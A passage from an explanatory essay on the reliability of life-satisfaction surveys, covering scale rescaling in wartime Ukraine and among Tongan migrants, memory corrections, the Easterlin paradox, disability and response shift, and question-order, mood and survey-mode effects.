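| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | $4 | 5.1 |

Richer sites did tend to be more satisfied. Fitting a line through the 19 averages gives

satisfaction = 4.7 + 0.9 × log₁₀(income)

so ten times the income goes with 0.9 more points. The line for Gallup's national averages has a similar slope but starts far lower:

ladder rating = 0.2 + 1.2 × log₁₀(income)

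At $1,000 a year, the predictions are 7.4 for the small communities and 3.8 for a country.

Part of this 3.6-point gap comes from differences in measurement. About one point could come from comparing answers to a satisfaction question with answers to the ladder. The income figures aren't quite comparable either, because national accounts are meant to include the food people grow for themselves, while the village estimates are based only on what villagers buy. Galbraith and colleagues cite an earlier study of 33 similar communities, in which total income was almost four times cash income once crops, livestock and forest products were counted. Multiplying a country's income by four raises its predicted rating by about 0.7 points. Both adjustments together still leave a gap of nearly two points, about the difference between a middling country and one of the most satisfied in the world.

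The wording may also have affected the answers. At four sites, the interviewers gave examples of what might make a life satisfying or unsatisfying, such as good or bad health and family problems, which may have reminded people of their own troubles. Those sites averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 at the other fifteen. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Galbraith and colleagues take this as a sign that the method didn't distort the results. But with only four sites in one group, the test could have missed even a fairly large distortion.

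The results also need caution when applied to Sen's question, because the interviewers spoke only to heads of households, meaning people with authority over the household's labour and resources. They aimed for a balance of men and women, but Sen's main examples are people without that authority. A widow who lives with her brother-in-law's family and eats last would probably not have been interviewed.

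### Low expectations or uncounted goods

People in a village with almost no money may rate their life satisfaction at 8 for two very different reasons. They may have good things that income doesn't measure, such as close families, time with friends, trust and a beautiful place to live. Or they may expect little because they have never seen much better. Most of these studies can't distinguish between the two explanations.

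Galbraith and colleagues favour the first explanation and cite other research that links life satisfaction to social support, trust, freedom and contact with nature. But their analysis doesn't test whether these factors explain the differences between their own sites. It shows that wealth accounts for only about 5% of the variation in individual satisfaction, while a model that includes the person's village accounts for about 35%. Something that people in a village share clearly matters a lot. It could be a strong community, or it could equally be a shared, perhaps modest, idea of what a good life is. Because one research partner collected the data at each site, it could even be the translation or the way one interviewer asked the question. In McGill University's *Survey of people living in small, rural communities around the world*, Galbraith says that the important factors may differ between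 societies, or that a few may dominate everywhere.

Asking respondents for their reasons hasn't helped much. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found average satisfaction slightly above neutral, and people who gave positive ratings often didn't explain them in any detail. Those who did give reasons mentioned health in all three societies and, somewhat less often, social life. These are real goods, so the answers slightly favour the first explanation, though people who have learned to want little are unlikely to give that as a reason.

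Field studies of the Maasai are ambiguous in the same way. The most traditional group reported the highest satisfaction, according to *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*. That group may have the closest community, but it probably also knows the least about how people live in Nairobi.

The German study by Clark and colleagues comes closest to separating the two. When someone has been poor for five years instead of one, their temperament, family and town are mostly the same as before, so their satisfaction should rise if their expectations are falling, but it doesn't. The domain ratings from the Calcutta interviews are weaker evidence. If people there had lowered their standards for everything, income should have scored about as well as family, but it scored clearly worse. However, standards might fall further in some parts of life than in others.

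A better test would be to follow villages as they get a road, a school or cheap phones and people learn how others live. If satisfaction fell while diets, health and friendships stayed the same, the old scores had depended partly on low expectations. Researchers would have to measure those things separately, starting before the change, since roads also let young people leave for the city, and their parents may be less satisfied simply because they miss them.

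Both explanations can also be true of the same village. A mother there may have more friends and a closer family than most people in London, and may also have lost a child to diarrhoea that clean water would have prevented. Her 8 could be an accurate measure of how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, but it would still be a bad reason not to build the well.

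## When the scale itself moves, in wartime Ukraine and among Tongan migrants

In 2018, Ukrainians rated their lives at 4.66 on average on the Cantril ladder. In 2023, the second year of the full-scale Russian invasion, the average was 4.67. Read literally, these answers mean that Ukrainians were as satisfied during the war as before it. Prati and Senik think the war did make them less satisfied, but that they also came to rate a worse life as a 4 or a 5. Their evidence comes from one extra question Gallup asked in 2023, about which step people had stood on five years earlier. The average answer was 6.56, almost two steps above the average they gave in 2018.

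### Turning remembered ratings into latent satisfaction

Prati and Senik describe the link between latent satisfaction and the reported rating with a simple formula:

LS = (h − k) / d

LS is the reported rating and h is latent satisfaction, measured in steps of the scale that people used in the first survey. The number k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved since then, and d is the size of a step now relative to a step then. In the first survey, k is 0 and d is 1, so the reported rating equals latent satisfaction.

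Suppose the whole scale shifts up by two steps, so k is 2 and d is still 1. Someone with a latent satisfaction of 8 now reports (8 − 2) / 1 = 6. If the scale stretches by 10% instead, so that d is 1.1 and k is 0, the same person reports 8 / 1.1 = 7.3. In both cases she is as satisfied as before but gives a lower number.

A retrospective rating adds a second equation. If people remember their past satisfaction and rate it on today's scale, the remembered rating and today's rating share the same k and d, and subtracting one from the other removes k:

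h(now) = h(before) + d × (LS now − remembered rating)

This still leaves three unknowns (h, k and d) and only two ratings, which aren't enough to determine both k and d. Prati and Senik therefore calculate one version that assumes the scale only shifted (d = 1) and another that assumes it only stretched or shrank (k = 0).

They also correct for memory errors. In January 2024, about 1,600 Americans rated their lives on the ladder, and two weeks later they said where they had stood at the time. On average, they placed themselves 0.12 points lower than they had originally. People's scales should hardly change in two weeks, so Prati and Senik treat the 0.12 as a memory error and add it to every remembered rating. They assume the average error is the same over five years as over two weeks.

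### How far satisfaction fell in Ukraine

With this correction, the remembered rating for 2018 becomes 6.68, compared with the 4.66 Ukrainians reported at the time. If the scale only shifted, the same life would get a rating about two points higher in 2023 than in 2018, so the 4.67 reported in 2023 corresponds to 2.66 on the 2018 scale. If the scale only shrank, d is 4.66 / 6.68 = 0.70, and latent satisfaction in 2023 is 4.67 × 0.70 = 3.26.

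| In steps of the 2018 scale | Shift only | Shrinking only |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible life in 2023 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Best possible life in 2023 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Latent satisfaction in 2023 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Fall since 2018 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Prati and Senik write that the fall is almost two steps in the shrinking version, but in their table it is 1.4. The fall of almost two steps is in the version where the scale shifts.

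Other versions are possible, because the fall equals 2.01 × d and so depends on how the size of a step changed. If the war made the worst life Ukrainians could imagine worse by four old steps and the best life worse by only one, the scale would cover 13 old steps instead of 10. Then d would be 1.3, and satisfaction would have fallen by 2.6 steps. This version fits the three averages as well as either version in the table, and it seems at least as plausible for a country under bombardment.

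The flat averages could also reflect who was interviewed. Gallup surveyed different people in the two years, and millions of Ukrainians had fled abroad by 2023. If the least satisfied people left, the average among those who stayed would look better. But this can't explain the whole gap. If a fifth of the population was out of Gallup's reach by 2023, and all of them had rated their lives at 0 in 2018, the rest would still have averaged only 5.8 that year, well below the 6.56 that people remembered. Either Ukrainians' scales changed or they remembered 2018 as better than it was.

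### The pandemic in Germany and France

Average life satisfaction in Germany was 7.61 in 2019 and 7.69 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022, Prati and Senik asked members of a German panel to rate each of the previous five years. The average ratings were 7.17 for 2019 and 6.58 for 2020, a fall of 0.59 points instead of a small rise. This result doesn't depend on the 0.12 correction, because adding the same amount to both years leaves the difference unchanged. It also fits the rise of about 25% in anxiety and depression worldwide during the pandemic. However, the respondents knew which year had brought the first lockdowns and may have marked it down for that reason.

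The French results suggest that this happens. About 1,800 people each quarter tell the French statistical institute how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were a year ago. Their average rose from 6.60 in 2019 to 6.72 in 2020, which Prati and Senik convert into a fall of 0.11 points. But in 2020, the French also gave the previous year a 6.72. On average they reported no change at all, and the fall in the corrected series comes from the 0.12 memory correction. (They usually rated the present 0.1 to 0.2 points above the year before, so 2020 was still a poor year by comparison.)

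A year later, the French gave 2020 only a 5.96. Under the correction, this implies that life improved a lot during 2021, with latent satisfaction that year at about 7.1, compared with 6.7 in 2019. It is hard to believe that the French were that much more satisfied in the second year of a pandemic than before it began. More likely, 2020 seemed worse to them in hindsight than it had at the time. The German ratings all date from 2022, so they could exaggerate the fall for the same reason.

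### Americans from 1959 to 2008

The *Easterlin paradox* is the finding that richer people and richer countries are more satisfied at any one time, yet a country's average satisfaction stays flat over decades of economic growth. Some economists, including Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, dispute that average satisfaction stays flat. Prati and Senik tested the paradox on American ladder ratings, starting with Cantril's interviews from 1959. The average rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008, but the increases coincided with switches from one survey series to another, and there was no clear trend within each series.

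Yet in every survey, Americans said their lives were better than five years earlier, by 0.74 points on average. If these gains had been real and the scale had stayed the same, the ratings would have risen.

Prati and Senik grouped the surveys into ten five-year periods and corrected each period using the next one. Americans reported an average satisfaction of 6.59 in the first period. In the second, they remembered it as 5.92, or 6.04 after the memory correction. If the scale only stretched, its steps grew by a factor of 6.59 / 6.04 = 1.09, and the 6.81 they reported in the second period equals 7.43 old steps. After nine such calculations, corrected satisfaction reaches 17.2 in 2004–2008. If the scale only shifted, it reaches 12.7. National income per person grew 2.7-fold over the same years, so corrected satisfaction rises with income and, as Prati and Senik put it, the paradox disappears.

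Both figures are above 10, the top of the 1959 ladder. Taken literally, they would mean that the average American in 2008 was more satisfied than someone living the best life that people in 1959 could imagine for themselves. Prati and Senik say we should probably not conclude that American happiness more than doubled, and that the truth likely lies between the flat series and the corrected one.

Whether the paradox disappears also depends heavily on how much people underrate their lives of five years ago, because the correction for this memory error enters nine calculations in a row and small mistakes in it add up. In the shift-only version, each extra 0.1 points of memory error lowers the final figure by 0.9 points. If Americans remember their lives five years ago as 0.74 points worse than they rated them at the time, instead of 0.12, the corrected series ends at 7.1, the same as the uncorrected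 reports. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 points and still found an increase.

The evidence on this is thin. Prati and Senik had 557 Britons recall their monthly income from one and two years earlier, and the average error was about the same for both. But people have payslips and bank statements to remind them of their income, and they were recalling at most two years back, not five. The two-week test may also understate the error, because some people will remember the number they gave.

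Harrison, in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, complains that researchers typically assume no rescaling occurs, and proposes a test that doesn't rely on memory. If the steps have grown, a life event that reduces satisfaction as much as before should lower ratings by fewer steps. For example, if d had risen to 1.6, a loss of 0.8 old steps would show up as 0.5 new ones. Harrison examined five major life events in about 650,000 German survey answers from 1991 to 2022. Their effects shrank by nearly 40%, which would mean that the steps had grown by about 60%. But the events themselves may have become easier to bear. Losing a job, for instance, may hurt less in a richer country where more people have savings.

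### The Tongan visa lottery

New Zealand gives some visas to people from Tonga by lottery, and about 10% of applicants succeed. For *Miserable Migrants?*, Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2015) surveyed successful and unsuccessful applicants two to five years later. Because luck decided who got a visa, the unsuccessful applicants' answers show roughly how the migrants would have answered if they had stayed in Tonga.

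The survey asked people to place themselves on a ladder of ten steps, with the poorest people on the first and the rich on the tenth. Although the migrants' incomes had risen substantially, they placed themselves no higher than the unsuccessful applicants did. But they placed their earlier position in Tonga an average of 0.75 steps below their present one. In the formula's terms, their wealth had risen by 0.75 steps and the scale had shifted up by about the same amount.

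The Tongan case is easier to interpret than Ukraine's because the ladder was about wealth. Researchers can check people's incomes, and a migrant's gain doesn't disappear because her standards rise. But the migrants may have thought the question was about their rank among the people around them. If so, a family in the middle in both Tonga and New Zealand would be right to give the same answer twice.

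Stillman and colleagues also found that the migrants did not report higher well-being, and attributed this to rescaling as well. That conclusion is less secure, because the migrants may have missed their relatives, or compared themselves with wealthier neighbours and really felt no better off. The lottery is good evidence that people reinterpret a scale when their surroundings change, but it doesn't show how much this affected the migrants' well-being ratings.

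### Drawing a life and asking about change

To look for rescaling, Mark Fabian, who studies well-being and public policy, asked 277 master's students and a representative sample of 1,050 Australians to draw a line showing how satisfied they had been over the past ten years. They also rated their current satisfaction from 1 to 10, then imagined themselves ten years earlier and gave the rating they would have given then.

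For 180 people, or 13.6%, the line didn't match the ratings. Some drew a large rise or fall but gave almost the same rating for both dates, including one person whose line moved nine points. Others drew a line that went one way while their ratings went the other. Fabian argues that poor memory can't explain this, because it should distort the line and the ratings equally. The drawings also showed little adaptation. Of the 640 people who drew sizeable ups and downs, only 75 finished about where they had started.

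The experiment works only if people can recall how they used the scale ten years ago. If they gave both ratings on today's scale, as Prati and Senik assume people do, rescaling wouldn't produce a clash. Some clashes may also come from careless answers, particularly online, where the three questions were mixed in with 57 others. Fabian accepts that his results are consistent with rescaling but don't prove it.

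A simpler approach is to ask people whether their satisfaction has changed. *Why you should measure subjective changes* (Kaiser and Prati, 2025) found that 37% of Britons who gave the same life-satisfaction rating two years running said they felt more or less satisfied than the year before. Life events explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in these direct answers as in the differences between yearly ratings. Rescaling may not fully explain these results, since a seven-point scale could also be too coarse to register small changes.

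Many people say that their scale has moved. Prati and Senik asked the Americans in their two-week study whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years. It had risen for 42% and fallen for 20%. Only 30% said that neither end of the scale had moved. However, the question gave the example of someone whose ideal income had gone up, which may have encouraged people to report a rise.

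Rescaling may not be large enough to overturn the results of panel studies. Kaiser's *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* used Britons' answers about whether they were more or less satisfied than a year ago to estimate how their use of the scale had changed. Their standards for a given rating usually rose and fell with their underlying satisfaction, and shifted especially strongly after unemployment and widowhood. So when people lose a job, their standards seem to drop, and their ratings understate the loss. But correcting for this rarely changed the sign of an effect or whether it was statistically significant. When a panel study finds a loss, there probably was one, though the study may underestimate its size.

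### Rescaling after a spinal injury

Disability researchers worry about the same problem, which they call *response shift*. The meaning of patients' ratings of their own lives may change because patients recalibrate the scale, give more weight to other parts of life, or come to define a good life differently. For example, a man having chemotherapy said his illness limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later, when he couldn't garden at all and had taken up reading, he said it limited them only "a little". He may have used the answers differently, or he may have found a hobby he could still enjoy, which would have made up for part of his loss.

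Two studies found signs of response shift after spinal cord injury. As Prati and Senik report, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2012) compared people's current satisfaction with their ratings of life before the injury and found substantial rescaling. Schwartz and colleagues (2018) tracked how the relationship between quality-of-life ratings and other facts about people's lives changed between one and five years after the injury. They concluded that people came to use the scale quite differently. This method avoids errors of memory, but Prati and Senik point out that it can't distinguish a change in how strictly people rate their lives from a change in what they value. If a man stops caring about sport and starts caring about his children's schooling, his ratings will depend on different facts even if his use of the scale hasn't changed.

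The average effect of response shift seems to be small. A 2006 meta-analysis by Schwartz and colleagues of 19 patient studies found mostly small effects, whose direction varied between studies. But a small effect can matter when the recovery is small too. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, and Oswald and Powdthavee estimated the recovery after severe disability at 0.19 points on a 7-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. A small response shift in the right direction could therefore produce all of that recovery, though not a full return after a drop of one standard deviation.

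Prati and Senik also applied their correction to disability, using the German panel from 1984 to 1987. It was the only large panel in which people reported every year both how satisfied they were and how satisfied they remembered being a year earlier. It included 348 new cases of disability. Without correction, satisfaction fell by 0.14 points in the year a disability began, with a standard error of 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 to a gain of 0.1. With the usual memory correction, the estimate is −0.15 if the scale only shifted and +0.09 if it only stretched or shrank. Neither estimate differs from zero at the 5% level.

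The estimates change a lot with the assumed memory error:

| Assumed memory error (points) | Effect of new disability, shift only | Effect of new disability, stretch only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| 0.12 | −0.15 | +0.09 |
| 0.24 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.42 |

The shift-only figures fall by almost exactly as much as the assumed error rises. This is probably because the regression equation has no constant term, so it compares the change among newly disabled people with zero instead of with the average change among everyone else. Any error in the memory correction then passes directly into the estimate. The results from Prati and Senik's British online panel are also inconclusive. Among 170 people with a new diagnosis or injury, satisfaction fell by 1.7 points out of 100 before correction and by about 1 point or less afterwards, and none of these changes was statistically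 significant.

So the correction doesn't reveal a hidden loss in the year a disability begins. But the dispute between the panel studies is mostly about the years afterwards, when ratings gradually rise again, and these estimates don't cover those years. Testing whether rescaling explains the recovery would require retrospective ratings from the same people for several years after onset. The German panel dropped its yearly question about past satisfaction in 1987. Prati and Senik recommend asking it every year, and asking at least once about life two weeks ago to estimate the memory error for that population.

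### What people remember about their own satisfaction

All of these corrections assume that people remember roughly how satisfied they were. In the German panel, people's ratings of the previous year correlated at only about 0.5 with the ratings they had actually given. Much of that mismatch is noise, which averages out over thousands of people, but a bias that depends on how people feel now would not. In AMSE's seminar summary *Alberto Prati*, Prati describes a study of more than 27,000 Britons whose reported changes in satisfaction often contradicted their yearly ratings. Shifts in the scale alone couldn't explain the contradictions, and he also found recall biases. In their 2022 paper *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik found that happy people tend to remember more improvement than their ratings showed, and unhappy people more decline.

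War poses a serious problem for the assumption that the memory error is always 0.12, because a miserable person in Kyiv in 2023 may remember 2018 as better than it felt. This would explain the whole Ukrainian result only if people overrated 2018 by 1.9 points on average. That is far more than any error in the two-week tests, and those errors went in the other direction. But nobody has measured how people remember peacetime during a war. Prati and Senik themselves advise against using 0.12 outside Western countries, because a similar test in South Africa found an error of more than 0.4.

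People may also infer their past from a belief about how they have changed. The psychologist Michael Ross described students who took a study-skills course that didn't improve their skills. A student who rated her skills at 6 both before and after the course would remember having started at 4, because she believed that courses work. Someone using the shift-only version of Prati and Senik's method would wrongly conclude both that her skills had improved by two points and that her scale had shifted up by two points. A man with a spinal injury who believes that such injuries ruin lives could likewise remember his old life as better than it felt.

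Prati and Senik do have evidence that their corrected ratings carry information. In the British online panel, life events explained 10% to 11% of the yearly changes in corrected satisfaction, compared with about 3% for the uncorrected ratings. But we should also expect this if people infer their past satisfaction from events. Someone who has just paid off a debt may reason that last year must have been worse. Their results on future events are more persuasive. In the German data, a rise in corrected satisfaction predicted marriage and childbirth in the following year better than a rise in uncorrected satisfaction did. People can't infer their satisfaction from an event that hasn't happened yet, although some of these couples were probably already engaged or expecting a baby.

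Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) used part of the same German data to test whether rescaling could account for changes in satisfaction after major life events. They compared people's ratings with what the same people remembered a year later and concluded that rescaling couldn't fully explain the pattern. Some rescaling may still occur, but the finding is evidence against treating every recovery in the panel studies as an artefact of the scale.

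Easterlin's objection, that people judge their past circumstances by their present standards, applies to Ukraine too. If the war worsened Ukrainians' circumstances by two steps and they lowered their standards by two steps, they would be as satisfied in 2023 as in 2018, yet would still rate 2018 at about 6.7. Prati and Senik accept that they can't rule this out. Using their corrected series means assuming that people don't adapt, and using the ordinary ratings means assuming that people don't rescale. They call both assumptions "implausibly extreme".

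## How much wording, mood and deliberate exercises shift an answer

War and emigration seem to change how people use a satisfaction scale over several years. Experiments from the 1980s suggested that things as minor as the weather or the previous survey question could change people's answers within minutes. If so, a disabled person's rating of 7 might depend more on the interview than on her life. Later studies with far more participants found that most of these effects are small, though one is large.

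### Mood and weather

In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore asked 61 students to describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then say how satisfied they were with their lives. In a second experiment, they interviewed 84 people by phone on sunny or rainy days. In both, people in a good mood reported more satisfaction than people in a bad mood.

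Schwarz and Clore thought that people use their current mood as a shortcut when rating their lives, instead of reviewing their lives as a whole. To test this, they led some participants to blame their mood on something unrelated to their lives. Bad moods then no longer lowered those participants' ratings. Schwarz and Clore later explained that they had deliberately chosen a design that favoured the rival theory, that the memories themselves changed the ratings. Someone who has just described a funeral would still have the sad facts in mind after blaming her mood on something else.

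But experiments of this kind were very small. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) cites a review by Yap and colleagues that found an average of 11 participants per group. Lucas worked on the later tests himself, so he isn't neutral, but some arithmetic supports him. With 11 people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.9 standard deviations, or 1.7 points on a 0 to 10 scale. If the real effect were a third of a point, it would be significant only in studies that overestimated it by a factor of about five or more.

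The published effects were also implausibly large, typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations. Describing a sad event has to lower someone's mood before the mood can lower her satisfaction rating. If it lowers her mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation drop in mood lowers satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations, her satisfaction should fall by 0.4 standard deviations. Yet the effects on satisfaction were at least as large as the effects such exercises usually have on mood itself.

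Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine new experiments with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. The combined effect of mood was about 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the average effect in the original experiments. Most of the nine results were not significant on their own, but this doesn't mean that mood has no effect, because reliably detecting an effect this small takes about 700 people per group.

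Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared almost a million Americans' life-satisfaction ratings with the weather on the day they answered, and found no sign that it systematically affected the ratings. One objection is that people answering a long survey might let a rainy-day mood influence their earlier answers, then discount it by the time they rate their lives. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, replies that this could have happened in the original study too, because participants had lived through hours of sun or rain before the phone call and had presumably judged many other things in that time.

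Ordinary changes in mood also seem to have little effect on people's answers. Lucas describes a study by Eid and Diener (2004) in which people's moods varied considerably over three months while their life satisfaction did not. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton 2011) found that Americans in Gallup's daily polls reported better moods at weekends, but their average ladder rating was practically the same every day of the week.

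Mood may still affect some kinds of question more than others. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes an experiment in which putting people in good or bad moods had little or no effect on how they described their work, health and personality. Job satisfaction, the item most like life satisfaction, was one possible exception, but the experiment tested so many items that this could be due to chance.

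### Questions about dating

In *Priming and communication*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) studied how a question about dating affected 360 students' ratings of their lives. In one experiment, students said how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were practically unrelated when the general question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first (summarised by Kahneman and colleagues, quoted by Econlib). A researcher who saw only the second set of answers would conclude that dating accounted for 44% of the differences in students' happiness.

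This kind of effect doesn't have to change the average rating. If the dating question moves a popular student from 6 to 7 and a lonely one from 6 to 5, their average is still 6. So the effect could badly mislead anyone trying to find out how much dating, or a disability, matters to people, even if the national average stays the same.

An earlier question can also have the opposite effect. Strack, Martin and Schwarz argued that respondents follow the rules of ordinary conversation, including not repeating themselves. A man who has just talked about his marriage may take "And how is your life?" to mean his life apart from the marriage. Their 1987 paper, *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, reports three experiments on when an earlier question pulls the general answer towards it and when it pushes the answer away.

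Schimmack and Oishi (2005) failed to reproduce the large differences. According to Lucas, their meta-analysis found that question order usually has only a small effect. They gave a good explanation, which is that people already think of their health and close relationships when they judge their lives, so a reminder adds little. People don't think of local buses, but a reminder wouldn't make buses seem important to how their lives are going. Only a topic that is both important and easily forgotten should have a large effect, and there may be few of those.

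### Questions about politics

Asking about politics first can lower life ratings by a large amount. In 2008, Gallup asked 1,000 Americans a day about politics immediately before the ladder question. From January 2009, it asked a random half of respondents the political questions first and the other half none. Those asked about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower. On inauguration day, when Gallup asked neither half about politics, the difference was only 0.15, which could be chance in samples of that size.

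Deaton's estimates for income and employment show how large 0.6 points is. Unemployed Americans rated their lives 0.82 points lower than people in full-time work, after he controlled for income, age, marital status and other characteristics. Each unit of the natural logarithm of income went with 0.412 more points, so doubling someone's income would add

0.412 × ln(2) = 0.29

The political questions therefore lowered ratings by about twice as much as halving people's incomes would. Unemployment would lower the national average by the same amount only if about three quarters of the population lost their jobs. The income and unemployment figures come from comparing different people, so they may only approximate the effects of losing money or a job.

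The effect distorted the ladder data from the financial crisis. On 6 April 2009, Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life. The gap between the two halves of the sample shrank to less than 0.1 points, and the national average rose more than on any other day in the three years Deaton studied. In the raw data, Americans seemed to have more than recovered from the crisis by that spring, although unemployment was still rising. Deaton's average, corrected for changes in the questionnaire, fell from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. His estimates predict a similar fall, of 0.06, for a 5% drop in income and a rise of five percentage points in unemployment. The order of the questions had an effect about ten times as large as this predicted fall.

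It isn't clear why politics matters so much. On Schimmack and Oishi's account, people should treat the president's performance much like the local buses. A bad mood is unlikely to be the whole reason, because 0.6 points is about twice the effect Yap and colleagues found when they deliberately tried to change people's moods. Some respondents may have thought the ladder question was still about the state of the country, which would explain why a single question about their personal life removed most of the effect. But about 16 questions later, the political questions still made people 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, so changing the subject didn't remove the effect of politics entirely.

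Lucas takes the success of the added question as a sign that surveys can easily avoid the problem, but Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, call the effects "not easily removed". They found that asking about the direction of the country lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of it, while asking about President Obama's performance raised African Americans' ratings. If a question raises some people's answers and lowers others', the average may look normal even though comparisons between groups are wrong.

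Question order matters for disability research because health surveys often ask about illness before life as a whole. Asking everyone the same questions in the same order doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because twenty questions about walking and climbing stairs might remind a healthy woman of her abilities and a disabled woman of her limitations. Panel surveys are safer if the order stays the same from year to year, but a question that meant little to someone before her injury may affect her strongly afterwards, which would exaggerate the drop in her satisfaction.

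### Asking the same person twice

Critics of satisfaction surveys often point out how inconsistent individual answers are. Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* quotes Schwarz and Strack's figures for how well answers correlate when the same people are asked twice, usually about 0.40 and no higher than 0.60 within one hour. Lucas, who defends the surveys, reports a similar correlation of 0.62 over a one-hour interview from his work with Freedman and Cornman, so the disagreement is about what causes the inconsistency.

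The first and second answers correlated equally well with how people had rated their lives in earlier years, at about 0.40 to 0.50. If the questions in between had pushed people's answers away from their usual view, the second answer should have correlated less well. Those questions also had no major effect on the second rating, so most of the inconsistency between the two answers is probably random noise.

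Studies that follow people for many years put the reliability of a single satisfaction question at 0.67 to 0.75. Reliability is the share of the differences between answers that reflects something lasting about the respondents. With a reliability of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the typical random error in one answer is

1.9 × √(1 − 0.7) = 1.0 points

A woman whose usual answer is 7 will often say 6 or 8, so a change of one point between two interviews shows very little about her. When the answers of 1,000 people are averaged, the typical error shrinks to 0.03 points. But if an earlier question lowers everyone's answer by 0.6 points, it lowers the average by 0.6 however many people answer, so question order is a bigger worry for national surveys than random error.

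Asking several questions reduces the noise in an individual's score. *A New Measure of Life Satisfaction* reports that scores on its six-item scale correlated at 0.90 over two weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people make up their satisfaction on the spot from whatever comes to mind. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* similarly argues that priming by recent thoughts can't explain why people's judgements are fairly stable.

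Stable answers can't show whether two people mean the same thing by a 7, because someone who always rates generously will also answer consistently. Ratings by friends and relatives help a little, because they don't depend on how the respondent uses the scale. Lucas cites a meta-analysis in which these ratings correlated with people's own ratings of their well-being at 0.42 on average.

### Interviewers, surveys and countries

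People may rate their lives more highly when they speak to an interviewer on the phone than when they fill in a web form, because it is embarrassing to tell a stranger that life is going badly. Testing this requires assigning the method at random, since people who prefer the web may be younger or healthier. Holford and Pudney (2013), in *Ask a silly question and get a silly answer?*, analysed such experiments in a British panel survey. The interview method affected reported satisfaction more than the scale labels or the position of the questions did. Moving a panel from interviews to web forms could therefore change reported satisfaction even if people's actual satisfaction stayed the same.

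Differences between whole surveys can be larger. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* compares the World Values Survey with Gallup's poll, which asked almost the same satisfaction question between 2007 and 2010. African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey. The two surveys often took place in different years and used slightly different scales, one from 1 to 10 and the other from 0 to 10. The World Values Survey showed people a card and asked the question fairly early, while Gallup asked it near the end, just before questions about income. These differences don't obviously explain a gap of 1.8 points.

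A national habit of choosing high numbers wouldn't explain the gap either, because it should raise a country's average in both surveys. The paper finds that estimates of what goes with high satisfaction are more robust than country rankings. The ladder's wording is also a problem. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) concluded from a study of 1,581 British adults that the image of a ladder makes people think about status and money.

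Vignettes are one way to check whether people in different countries use the scale differently. A vignette is a short description of an invented life, which respondents rate on the same scale as their own. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their own lives at 5. They then read about Maria, who is ill and lives alone, and Tomas, who is healthy, has a steady job and sees his friends every week. Ana gives Maria 2 and Tomas 8, while Ben gives them 4 and 7. Ben's own life is a third of the way from Maria's to Tomas's. On Ana's scale, that is

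2 + (5 − 4) × (8 − 2) / (7 − 4) = 4

So Ben's 5 corresponds to a 4 from Ana, and he is probably less satisfied than she is. We need two vignettes to tell whether Ben's whole scale is higher than Ana's or his steps are a different size, and this works only if the steps within each person's scale are equal.

The method assumes that people judge invented lives by the same standard as their own, and that everyone imagines the same life when they read the description. The second assumption is especially doubtful for disability. Suppose a vignette describes a man who uses a wheelchair, and a woman who uses one herself gives his life a 7 while a healthy man gives it a 3. She may be a generous rater, but she may also know from experience that his life is probably better than the healthy man thinks. In that case, a researcher who attributed the whole difference to how the two raters use the scale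 would wrongly adjust her rating of her own life downwards.

### Gratitude exercises and treatment for depression

Gratitude exercises and treatment for depression are meant to change how people feel about their lives, so a higher rating afterwards isn't necessarily an error. But it is hard to tell a lasting gain in satisfaction from a passing mood or an eagerness to please the researcher.

In a typical gratitude exercise, people regularly write down things they are thankful for. Half the students in Schwarz and Clore's first experiment did something very similar when they described a happy event. A small rise in ratings straight after the exercise could therefore be a mood effect like the one Yap and colleagues measured. To avoid a related problem, the developers of the six-item scale excluded Americans from their study because Thanksgiving fell between the two tests and might have affected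 the answers.

It would be more convincing to compare people's ratings several weeks after they stopped the exercise with ratings from people who had done another writing task and expected it to help as much. Even then, a lasting rise could have different causes. Some people might enjoy their days more because they notice pleasant things, while others might lower their standards. A woman who writes every evening that she can still use her hands may start to judge her life against the possibility of losing them. This deliberate reference-point shift would make her more satisfied, although nothing else about her life had improved.

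Successful treatment for depression is more likely to change latent satisfaction, not only the answer a person gives. Depression can take away people's energy, sleep and interest in almost everything for months. Someone who recovers may enjoy her days again, go back to work and see her friends, so her feelings and her circumstances both improve. A depressed person may judge her life too harshly, but if she rates it at 3 because it seems worthless to her, she really is dissatisfied with it.

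Comparing patients before and after treatment would exaggerate the benefit, because people tend to seek help when they feel especially bad. Suppose a trial recruits people who rate their lives at 3, from a population that averages 7. With a reliability of 0.7, their expected rating at a second interview is

7 + 0.7 × (3 − 7) = 4.2

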